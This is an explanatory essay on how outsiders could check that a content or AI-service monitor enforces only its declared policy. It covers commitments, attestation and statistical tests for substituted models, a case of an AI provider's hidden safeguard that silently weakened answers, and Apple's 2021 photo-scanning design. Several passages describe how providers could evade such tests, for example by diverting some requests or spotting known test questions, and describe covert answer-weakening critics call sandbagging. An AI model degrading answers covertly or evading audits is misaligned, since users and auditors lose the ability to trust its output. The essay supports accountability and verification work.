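# Verifying that an AI monitor enforces only its declared policy

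## What an outsider would have to check

A monitor is a system that scans content or requests and acts when something matches its targets. Many online services use monitors on what their users store, send or type. For example, a photo service compares uploads with codes computed from known images of child sexual abuse, and an AI company passes prompts through classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into categories such as weapons or self-harm. The operator is the company or public body that runs the monitor and can change it. Operators usually publish a declared policy that describes what the monitor looks for and what happens on a match.

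OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Few people object to monitoring for child sexual exploitation, but the worry is that the same machinery would find other things equally well. An operator, or a government pressuring one, could retarget the monitor by pointing it at leaked documents or a banned flag while leaving the declared policy unchanged. Users, researchers, regulators and civil society groups have the most reason to notice retargeting, but they are mostly outsiders without the operator's access, and what they could check depends on how the monitor is built.

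### From content to action

Scheffler and Mayer's survey *SoK* (2023), on moderation in end-to-end encrypted services, distinguishes detection, response and transparency. Transparency is how users verify and contest the system. In detection and response, a function turns content into a code or a score, the monitor compares the result with a stored list or a threshold, and a match triggers an action.

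For known images, the function is a perceptual hash, which computes a short code from each image. Similar-looking images get the same or nearly the same code, so a resized copy still matches. The stored codes form the target list. Matching can fail because two different images share a code (a collision) or because someone has altered an image until its code no longer matches (evasion). For text or uncatalogued images, the function is a classifier that outputs a score, and the threshold sets how high the score must be to count as a match.

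AI companies use both kinds. OpenAI (2025) lists hash-matching and blocklists among its guardrails, alongside reasoning models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a newer monitor, Private Safety Processing, for business customers whose prompts the company has promised not to keep. Automated systems review each request together with related ones, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement. However, OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, so the action taken depends on how the monitor classifies the content.

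### Where the target can move

The obvious place to check is the list of entries that the monitor matches images against. An operator can make the monitor find one more image by adding one entry. Because the entries are codes rather than pictures, even someone reading the list could not tell if a new entry came from a political leaflet.

A model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public disclosures of nine AI providers and found that the identifier "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases that DeepSeek documented over nineteen months. An operator can also retrain a safety classifier without announcing it, which Abraham and Bucknall count as a silent update even if the main model is unchanged.

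An outsider would also have to check the monitor's threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the filters of four AI vendors, one of which, Google's Vertex AI, lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds in each of four harm categories. If an operator lowered the threshold on its own monitor, the monitor would catch content that the operator had never described as a target, even though the model had not changed.

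Even if nothing earlier in the pipeline changes, a match that used to trigger a warning can start to trigger a report to the police, or a copy to an agency that was not on the distribution list before.

An operator can also run different versions for different people. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API does not apply to the same GPT-5 models. Microsoft documents its filter, but an operator acting covertly could send the altered list to one country or one journalist while everyone else tested a clean one. There is a precedent for software that behaves well in front of examiners. Volkswagen designed its engine control software to defeat emissions tests, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) recall in *Accountable Algorithms*.

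Finally, the operator can leave the declared monitor unchanged and add a second one. Google runs a classifier for suspected child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's models through Vertex, and Ansari notes that this is separate from Anthropic's own filtering. Google documents the classifier, so this isn't retargeting, but it shows that two monitors can run on the same path. An outsider who fully checked Anthropic's filter would still not have examined Google's.

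To exclude all of these, an outsider would need evidence for five claims:

1. The list or model is fixed, and with it the threshold and the rule for what happens on a match.
2. Everyone gets the same one.
3. Its content matches the declared policy.
4. Nothing else runs: no second monitor, no further recipient.
5. All this stays true over time.

The claims are largely independent. A list can be fixed, identical for every user, and wrong from the first day. The fifth claim is hard to meet because operators have good reasons to make changes, since new abuse images keep turning up and classifiers need repair. "Fixed" can therefore only mean fixed until the next visible update. Kroll and colleagues note that many US jurisdictions required certified voting software and then ran uncertified updates because officials wanted a new function or a bug fix. Judging by public documents and ordinary API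 access, Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine AI providers let an outsider match the system being served to the one described in its safety evaluation, and none tied its content policy to a particular model version.

### Why operators do not just publish the list

Publishing everything would settle a good part of this, and operators have three serious reasons not to.

Abuse images are illegal to hold, so no operator can publish them for inspection. Publishing only their hashes is also unsafe. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports an attack that worked against all the commonly used perceptual hashes, and concludes that the hashes need almost as much protection as the original pictures. A public list could therefore harm the people in those pictures again.

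Evasion is the next reason. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax audits. Once the public knows which items on a return count as signs of fraud, cheats adjust their returns and the signs stop working. The same holds for classifiers. The system in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) depends on the guardrail's code being public, and the paper concedes that a malicious developer can study that code to get round the guardrail.

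The last reason is commercial. Lenders guard their underwriting formulas as trade secrets, and AI companies treat their classifiers in much the same way. Ansari describes Anthropic's enforcement of its usage policy as opaque and server-side. Secrecy is a real obstacle, but it is the weakest of the three arguments against outside checks because it protects only the operator.

Full publication would also be insufficient, because a published list does not prove that the scanner on a given server uses it. Kroll and colleagues point out that however open a rule is, people can still wonder whether anyone applied it in their own case.

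### Checking a secret

Kroll and colleagues wrote about visa lotteries, tax audits and airport searches, where the authority also needs to keep some of its rule secret. They set a modest standard, procedural regularity, which requires the authority to apply the same rule to everyone and to settle it before knowing who the subjects will be. Two cryptographic tools let an authority demonstrate this without revealing the rule.

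A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The operator computes a short code from a secret file and publishes the code. Outsiders cannot work out the file from the code, and the operator cannot later produce a different file that matches it. To reveal the file, the operator releases it with an opening key, and anyone can check that the two match the published code.

For a long list, the usual form is a root hash, a single short code computed from all the entries. For example, take a target list with four entries, using three-digit numbers in place of the real hashes. A fixed rule combines each pair of neighbours by adding three times the first number to seven times the second and keeping the last three digits. The pair 412 and 087 gives 1,236 + 609 = 1,845, which is shortened to 845. Applying the same rule to the other pair, and then to the two results, leaves one number, the root hash.

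| | Original list | Third entry replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 412, 087, 930, 256 | 412, 087, 518, 256 |
| First pair | 845 | 845 |
| Second pair | 582 | 346 |
| Root | 609 | 957 |

The operator publishes 609 and keeps the list. If it later swaps 930 for 518, the root becomes 957, and anyone who wrote down the old number knows that something has changed. The structure is a Merkle tree, and *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) gives the same recipe: hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one value remains. The toy rule is far too weak for real use, since a cheat could easily find another list that also ends in 609. Real trees use a cryptographic hash function, for which finding two inputs with the same output is computationally infeasible. (A perceptual hash is built for nearly the opposite purpose, to give similar inputs the same code.)

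The tree can also be used to check a single entry. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) gives an example with four items. Someone who has 930 and receives 256 and 845 from the operator can recompute the root, 609, and confirm that 930 is on the list without seeing the first two entries.

But nobody can tell from 609 what the entries are. The number 930 might come from an abuse image or from a leaflet. If the operator had put 518 on the list on the first day, the root would have been 957 from the start and would never have changed. So a root hash is good evidence for the first claim but no evidence for the third.

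The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets the holder of secret data convince someone that a statement about the data is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues combine it with separate commitments to the decision rule, the input in a particular case, and the outcome. The proof shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed input, yields the committed outcome. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) applies the idea to AI services, where a user could check that an answer is consistent with a model the provider has publicly committed to. For large models, this is still at the research stage. Ansari found no vendor offering such proofs and estimates that their cost is orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable.

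*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) recounts a later analysis of Kroll's original protocol, which found that any subject could falsely accuse the authority of misbehaviour. The fix added digital signatures and a second commitment, made by the subject. The flaw would matter for monitors too, because if users can frame an operator, the operator can easily dismiss any true accusation as false.

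The legal scholar Pauline Kim raised a different objection in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues. She argued that technical tools alone will not prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Kroll and colleagues had already conceded that a consistently applied rule may be a bad one. The third claim poses the corresponding problem for target lists, because cryptography can show whether a list has changed, but somebody has to judge what is on it.

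This calls for an audit. Computer scientists use that word for a review of the records of what a system did with its inputs. Social scientists also use it for testing a system from outside by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. Auditing a target list takes more than either method, because the auditor must also see the source images or rely on the word of someone who has.

To check the second and fifth claims, outsiders need a shared place to compare what they find. A transparency log is a public, append-only record that lets anyone check what an operator published and when. An operator can still show different readers different histories (a split view), so readers must compare what they see or rely on independent witnesses. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) applies this approach to a blocklist by having auditors collect successive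 checkpoints of the list's hash tree and test them for consistency. The auditors see only hashes, so the operator can reasonably let anyone run the check.

### Proving that nothing else runs

The fourth claim is the hardest to check because it is a negative. A root hash fixes the list the operator committed to, and a zero-knowledge proof ties an output to a committed classifier. Neither rules out a second, uncommitted list or a copy of the prompt that went to another machine first. To support the claim, an outsider would have to account for everything that handles the content.

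Testing from outside cannot show that a monitor enforces only its declared policy. A tester finds only the targets she thinks to try, and she cannot observe a match whose only effect is a quiet report to a third party. Kroll and colleagues rank black-box evaluation as the least powerful of the available methods. Testing may also breach a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either outright or through clauses on competing products that could plausibly cover it.

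Logs have a similar limit, which is clearest in a design for court-ordered surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) deals with the sealed orders by which US judges let police obtain user data from technology companies. (*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by Goldwasser and Park, makes a related proposal for secret laws.) In the 2018 design, judges post commitments to their orders on a public ledger. Police and companies post commitments to their requests and responses, with zero-knowledge arguments that each follows from a valid order. The public can then check the chain from order to response without learning who is under surveillance.

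Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force the entries in a log to correspond to real events. Their design relies on the police and the company each seeing what the other does and being able to report it to the judge. If the two collude, they can post nothing, and the only remaining safeguard is a judge who asks for the paperwork when the data turns up as evidence. A company that scans its own users' content is harder to trust, because it does everything itself and no other party would notice a missing entry.

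Special hardware comes closest to a boundary. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area that keeps code and data safe even from the machine's owner. Attestation is a statement, signed by that hardware, that identifies the loaded software by a cryptographic digest. An outsider compares this digest with the one expected for the published code. Jin and colleagues used trusted execution and attestation together to show that an AI agent's answer had passed through its declared guardrail. In simulations, they altered the guardrail's code ten times, and verification detected every change.

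They asked only whether the declared guardrail ran, not whether another monitor ran alongside it. They assume that the developer can read the user's messages, because the developer usually relays them to and from the agent. A second monitor could therefore read the messages along that route without changing the attestation. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that running software inside the protected area does not by itself restrict what it sends over the network or writes to disk. Somebody must therefore also read the code and establish how it behaves. The limits of monitoring are even harder to establish on a phone. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* that mobile operating systems are too opaque for anyone to verify easily that client-side scanning (scanning on the user's own device)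 targets only material that everyone agrees is illegal.

Some of this hardware is already on sale, and Shiina and colleagues cite a confidential inference service from Microsoft. None of the four vendors in Ansari's September 2026 comparison (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered attested inference through its ordinary API, so their customers had no signed statement to check.

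## Claude Fable 5: a safeguard that users could not see

Customers who get no signed statement about the software serving them must rely on what the company publishes and what they can learn by sending requests. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a safeguard that silently weakened some of its answers. Outsiders learned of the safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it in writing. Research on black-box testing suggests that they would have struggled to discover it otherwise.

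### From release to reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners only. The two have the same underlying weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen each request. When a classifier in Anthropic's apps flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice.

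Another safeguard took effect without notifying users. It applied to requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the pipelines and computing infrastructure for training large language models. Anthropic disclosed it in the two models' *System Card* (2026), a document reporting the company's safety tests of the models. The disclosure was on page 13 of 319, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

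The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (2026). Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but users had no way to check this estimate.

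Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer. It could modify the prompt before the model received it. It could apply a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards or away from some behaviour. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights to the model. In each case, the reply would still be labelled Fable 5.

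Anthropic said it imposed the restriction to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson later also cited national security, saying the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips.

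Objections came within hours, and most concerned the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did for biology. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected other reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the case that safety talk is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

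Late on Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic backed down and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that API requests would return a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". The copy of the card on Anthropic's site has a changelog dated 11 June, which lists a new description of the safeguard in section 1.5 and related edits elsewhere. The revised section omits both the original wording and the 0.03% estimate, so readers who want to know what the policy was on 9 June have to rely on people who quoted it, such as Willison.

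Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the card. Outsiders therefore had at most three days to detect the hidden version of the safeguard in operation.

### Declared, but hidden in operation

Anthropic had declared what the safeguard looked for, what happened on a match, and that users would not be told. Nobody has shown that it did anything else, so this is not a proven case of secret retargeting. But users had no sign of when the safeguard acted on their own requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that a researcher could never know if a particular request had been affected, because a weakened answer can look like the best answer the model can give.

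Anthropic's declarations may not have agreed with one another. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* compares the card with Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Under the Constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Forethought thinks the safeguard plausibly broke that commitment. Anthropic could reply that the Constitution is a target for training, while the safeguard acted on the running service. But a customer who had read the Constitution and missed page 13 would have misunderstood the product. An outsider checking a monitor against its declared policy first has to establish which document contains the policy.

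Forethought's larger worry is that a company could use the same mechanism without disclosing it. The company could make a model less honest on a sensitive question or more favourable to one government, and limit the change to a political party or a single person. Engineers could introduce such a change and quickly withdraw it, perhaps under government pressure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did any of this, but the events of June showed that a leading AI company could run a hidden, conditional intervention in a commercial product.

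### The argument for hiding it

Anthropic explained why it made the safeguard invisible in a statement to developers, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and would let it release the model sooner.

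The reasoning about probing is sound, since an attacker can rephrase a request until the notices stop. To withstand that, the operator has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. Fable 5's visible safeguards did this. On 10 June, Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the question triggered a downgrade. When Anthropic made the model-development safeguard visible as well, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

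Still, hiding the safeguard's operation had limited benefit. Anthropic had announced the safeguard, so anyone building a competing model knew to expect it. The secrecy only kept them from knowing whether it had affected a particular request. Honest users couldn't tell either, so those the classifier flagged by mistake didn't know they had reason to complain.

Critics feared that the restriction would keep academics from benchmarking the model. If a safeguard is silent and the model fails a test question about training methods, an evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard intervened.

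The visible safeguards suggest how large that confusion could be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the independent benchmarking company Vals AI tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those in which Opus 4.8 took over.

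The testers could separate these figures only because each switch left a trace. Separating them still took work because Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. If the answers had been silently weakened instead, the testers would have had no trace to find and would have published a single blended score as Fable 5's own.

### Tests for a substituted model

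Most research on black-box testing of AI services deals with a simpler kind of cheating, in which a company charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. Much as with Fable 5, the tester wants to know whether the service behaves like the model it is supposed to be.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia text to continue, to the service and to a reference copy of the model that she trusts. She collects about ten replies per prompt from each, or 250 a side. For any two replies to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). She then computes a distance:

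distance = average matches within the reference replies + average matches within the service's replies − 2 × average matches between the two sets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two replies from the reference model match in 12 positions on average, and so do two replies from the service. If a reference reply and a service reply also match in 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0, as expected from a single model. If they match in only 9, the distance is 6. Because replies vary by chance, the tester repeats the calculation many times with both sets of replies taken from the reference model. She flags the service only if its distance is larger than 95% of those results.

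In simulations, the test detected a typical altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11, at less than a dollar per audit. Only two of the nine companies involved had disclosed an optimisation that changes the model's output. The results call for some caution because Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this, and anyone can rerun the analysis because the code is public.

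A flag does not prove dishonesty, because a faulty setting can also change the output. A pass proves even less, because the test covers only the samples evaluated. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The test caught some whose answers differed from the official ones, but the paper warns, for that reason, against treating a pass as proof that a service faithfully serves the model it advertises.

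The tests have since become much cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a service to pick one item from a short set of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some items more often than others, so the tally of its answers works as a fingerprint. The audit puts five such questions 50 times each and compares the tallies with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. A chi-squared test measures the difference on each question, and a formula combines the five results. The paper's experiments covered every pairing of claimed and actual model among 16 recent models. For the four models whose costs were analysed, an audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

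Like Gao's, their method cannot identify the cause of a difference. Another model, a hidden prompt or an added search tool could each produce the same result, and for some models the method can flag even a minor change of settings.

Both papers report their best results for services that treat every request alike. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that tried to avoid detection by sending some requests to the genuine model and the rest to a quantised copy. When the copy handled only 20% of requests, Gao's test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it falsely flags an honest one. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those.

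A tester also cannot simply compare answers word for word. Cai and colleagues set several services and their own machines to give the most likely reply every time, and the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts. They concluded that no software method works reliably against a determined adversary, and saw more promise in attested hardware. The 2026 test by Miao and colleagues does not overturn that conclusion. They accept that a dishonest service might spot their questions, and they estimate the share of requests a service diverts by assuming it is the same for every kind of request.

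### Finding 0.03% of requests

These tests, as designed, would not have detected Fable 5's safeguard, because it depended on the topic of the request. Asking a model to pick a colour or continue a Wikipedia paragraph has nothing to do with training language models, so the classifier would have let the request through and the tester would have examined the unweakened model.

Gao found that after a single round of fine-tuning on computer code, a Llama model's replies to the Wikipedia prompts had changed enough for the test to detect more than half the time. If Anthropic had altered Fable 5 permanently, prompts on unrelated subjects might have exposed the change. But an alteration that applies only to flagged requests leaves all other replies unchanged.

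The tester would also have had no reference to compare Fable 5 with. Gao and colleagues could use the weights that Meta publishes, and Miao and colleagues mostly used the developer's official service. Anthropic does not publish its weights, and its official service was the one that needed testing. The closest substitute was Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Gao's test can also compare a service with its own past behaviour, but Fable 5 had the safeguard from the first day, so there was no earlier behaviour without it to compare.

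Without a reference, a tester could still send a wide variety of requests and look for odd answers. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, the chance that it affects none of *n* random requests is 0.9997ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 10,000 requests.

| Random requests | Expected number affected | Chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.075 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 95% |

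The main obstacle for a tester is that only about three in 10,000 answers (0.03%) would be weakened, with nothing to mark them. Gao's test was already no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the wrong model, a share more than 600 times larger. Cost is a smaller obstacle. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, according to Interconnects, 10,000 answers of a thousand tokens each would cost about $500, plus a little for the prompts.

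The figure of 10,000 is also optimistic because it assumes a random sample of requests from all of Anthropic's traffic, which no outsider can draw. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand, so a tester who sent 10,000 requests from her own ordinary work would most likely never have triggered it.

Someone who had read the card could write requests about pretraining pipelines, most of which might trigger the classifier. She would still have to judge whether the answers were worse than Fable 5 could produce. Testing is therefore far more useful against a declared target than an undeclared one, which the tester would first have to guess.

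Some testers never sampled the model because Anthropic required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified evaluations on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Any result could also have become outdated, because Anthropic could retune the classifiers at any time.

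### Evaluators with inside access

Anthropic's staff could compare the model with and without the safeguard, which outsiders could not do. The *System Card* reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Staff tracked the problem using outward signs and probes of the model's internal activity, and found no increase in apparent distress in the version they launched.

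In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation for frontier developers that would place outside evaluators inside the labs. Such an evaluator could in principle read a classifier's instructions, count how often it fires, compare answers with the safeguard on and off, and look for targets that the company had not declared.

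How much an evaluator would learn depends on her mandate. Amodei's plan is about the pace of AI development, and evaluators appointed under it might concentrate on what new models can do. External testers already examine versions of Anthropic's models before release, including some without harmlessness training. But the June safeguard was part of the running service, so to check it she would need access to the live system and its logs, and the right to return after each change. The public would also have to take her word for what she found, unless the company provided evidence that others could check, such as attested servers or proofs that a committed model ran.

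Forethought proposes an easier interim step. AI companies could pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers under certain conditions, and prominently disclose any they do use. An employee who found a hidden one would then have a clear reason to blow the whistle. Forethought admits that this protection is "rather weak" and expects third-party verification to replace it. The pledge's advantage is that it relies on people who can see the system, whereas customers in June 2026 could see only the answers.

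## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on phones

Anthropic offered users no way to check its hidden safeguard. Five years earlier, Apple had announced a monitor for iPhones with several checks meant to assure outsiders that it would search only for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple never launched the monitor, but the company had published the design in detail, including the cryptography, and critics examined each of its assurances.

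The plan was a form of client-side scanning, because the first half of the work would happen on the phone. It was to start in the United States and cover only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, so users could avoid it by turning iCloud Photos off. Apple also announced a feature that warned children about nude pictures in its Messages app. Abelson and colleagues thought that announcing the two together might have confused the public debate. The Messages feature used a classifier, reported nothing to Apple, and launched that December.

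### From photo to report

The phone would compute each photo's NeuralHash, Apple's own perceptual hash, before the photo left the device. Two images match only if their NeuralHashes are identical, whereas Microsoft's PhotoDNA also matches images whose hashes are close.

The phone would then compare the code with a target list supplied by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such images, and by other child-safety organisations. Apple did not want users to learn which photos matched, because they might use that information to evade the monitor, and it did not want to learn anything itself about photos that did not match. It therefore used private hash matching, which compares a user's content with a secret target list so that neither side learns more than the protocol allows.

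*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the protocol. Apple first blinds the list by combining every hash with a secret number. It stores each blinded entry in a table, at a position that depends on the original hash, and fills the empty positions with random values. A phone can work out where a photo's entry would be, but it cannot tell whether the value there comes from that photo, comes from another image or is random.

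Suppose, in a toy version with small numbers, that Apple's secret is 7 and a listed image has the hash 20, so the table holds 7 × 20 = 140. Phones also receive a public value derived from the secret, which in the toy version is 7 itself. For each photo, the phone picks two random numbers, say 5 and 4, and computes two results. It sends the first to Apple and uses the second as an encryption key, which it does not share. Apple's server multiplies the number it receives by 7 to get its own key.

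| | Listed image | Another photo at the same table position |
|---|---|---|
| Photo's hash | 20 | 23 |
| Number the phone sends (5 × hash + 4) | 104 | 119 |
| Phone's key (5 × 140 + 4 × 7) | 728 | 728 |
| Server's key (7 × number received) | 728 | 833 |

The keys match only for the listed image, so the server can decrypt that photo's data but not the other's. The phone performs the same steps for both photos and gets no indication of which one matched. In the toy example, a user could recover the hash by dividing 140 by 7. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve instead of numbers, which makes it infeasible to work back from the public value to the secret.

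The phone sends the encrypted data to Apple with the photo, in what Apple called a safety voucher. The voucher includes a "visual derivative" of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy, under two layers of encryption. A match lets the server remove only the outer layer. The key to the inner layer stays on the phone, which puts one share of the key into each voucher. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten, so any ten shares can recover the secret but nine reveal nothing. For iCloud Photos, Apple planned a threshold of about 30 matching photos.

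Apple did not want to know how many matches an account had while the account was below the threshold, so phones would also send some synthetic vouchers, which look like matches but contain no usable share. In *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (Educated Guesswork), Eric Rescorla, a security engineer then at Mozilla, pointed out that the server could still estimate the number if it knew how often phones sent synthetic vouchers. In *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI (ftPSI-AD)* (Open Privacy), the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis complained that the protocol paper refers readers to another Apple document for how phones choose the synthetic matches, but that document does not explain it.

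Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would open the matching vouchers and check the low-resolution copies with a second, secret perceptual hash. Apple employees would then look at the copies. If they confirmed that the pictures showed abuse, they would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal.

### One in a trillion

Apple aimed for less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging any given account. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, published about a week after the announcement, Apple (2021) reported that it had compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's hashes and found three false matches. A further 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults produced none. To be safe, Apple assumed a much higher false-match rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any that existed, then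 chose the threshold to meet its target.

The arithmetic is sound if false matches are independent. If one photo in a million matches falsely, an account would need roughly six million photos before its chance of collecting 30 false matches reached one in a trillion. Rescorla thought the procedure was reasonable for accidental matches, but not against an attacker who builds innocent-looking pictures to match entries on the list.

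In Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, Lewis objected that 100.5 million photos is a small sample for a service of this size, since WhatsApp alone handled 4.5 billion a day in 2017. The error rate also depends on the kind of photo and on the length of the target list, which Apple had not disclosed. Outsiders knew almost nothing about the test photos. If NeuralHash did worse on some subjects than on others, one person's false matches might not be independent.

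She also noticed that Apple had reserved the right to change the threshold, as long as the chance of wrongly flagging an account stayed within one in a trillion. At the error rate Apple measured, rather than the one it assumed, a threshold of only about nine would meet that condition for the same six-million-photo library.

None of this addresses retargeting. If someone deliberately added a political leaflet to the list, a photo of the leaflet would match it correctly, and the false-match rate would not change.

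### Apple's safeguards against retargeting

The *Security Threat Model Review* addressed that danger separately and set a high standard. Apple said it had designed the system so that "a user need not trust Apple, any other single entity", or even a group of organisations under one government. The review's detailed requirements are close to the five claims an outsider would have to check.

| Claim | Apple's requirement | Safeguard |
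|---|---|---|
| 1. The list and rules are fixed | Nobody can secretly change the list or the matching software | Signed operating system, published root hash |
| 2. Everyone gets the same | Nobody can give chosen accounts a different list or different software | One operating system worldwide |
| 3. The content matches the policy | Only abuse images went into the list | Two-jurisdiction rule, audit, human review |
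| 4. Nothing else runs | The software compares photos with the list and with nothing else | Code inspection by researchers |
| 5. All this stays true | No separate requirement | A root hash for every new version |

#### Two jurisdictions

Apple could not look at the images behind the hashes, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold them. It therefore assumed that some of the hashes it received might come from other pictures, either by mistake or because someone had coerced the supplier. To guard against this, it planned to ship only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had submitted independently. If US officials pressed NCMEC to add the hash of a leaked document, Apple would discard it unless a foreign organisation had submitted the same hash.

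This protects well against one corrupt organisation or one government acting alone, but users must still trust that governments will not cooperate. In Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, Rescorla suggested that two governments could add each other's pictures to their lists, perhaps through an existing arrangement such as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. He also asked who the second organisation was, since Apple had named only NCMEC. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Apple would have to accept the list or redefine what counts as a separate jurisdiction.

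The rule also works only if Apple applies it, and the cryptography does not force Apple to. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server could secretly enlarge the list by filling the table's empty positions with extra hashes. A third party who knew both the original hashes and the finished table could certify that this had not happened. Apple chose to address the problem through "measures implemented outside of the cryptographic protocol".

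#### One operating system and a root hash

The target list, NeuralHash, the threshold and the matching code would all ship inside the phone's operating system, which Apple signs and distributes in the same form to every user worldwide. The phone would never download any of them separately. An operator that wanted to give one journalist a different list would have to build a different version of the operating system for her.

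For each version, Apple would publish the threshold and a root hash of the blinded list on a support page. Users could find the root hash of their own copy in the phone's settings and compare it with the published one. If the hashes matched, the user had the same list as everyone else.

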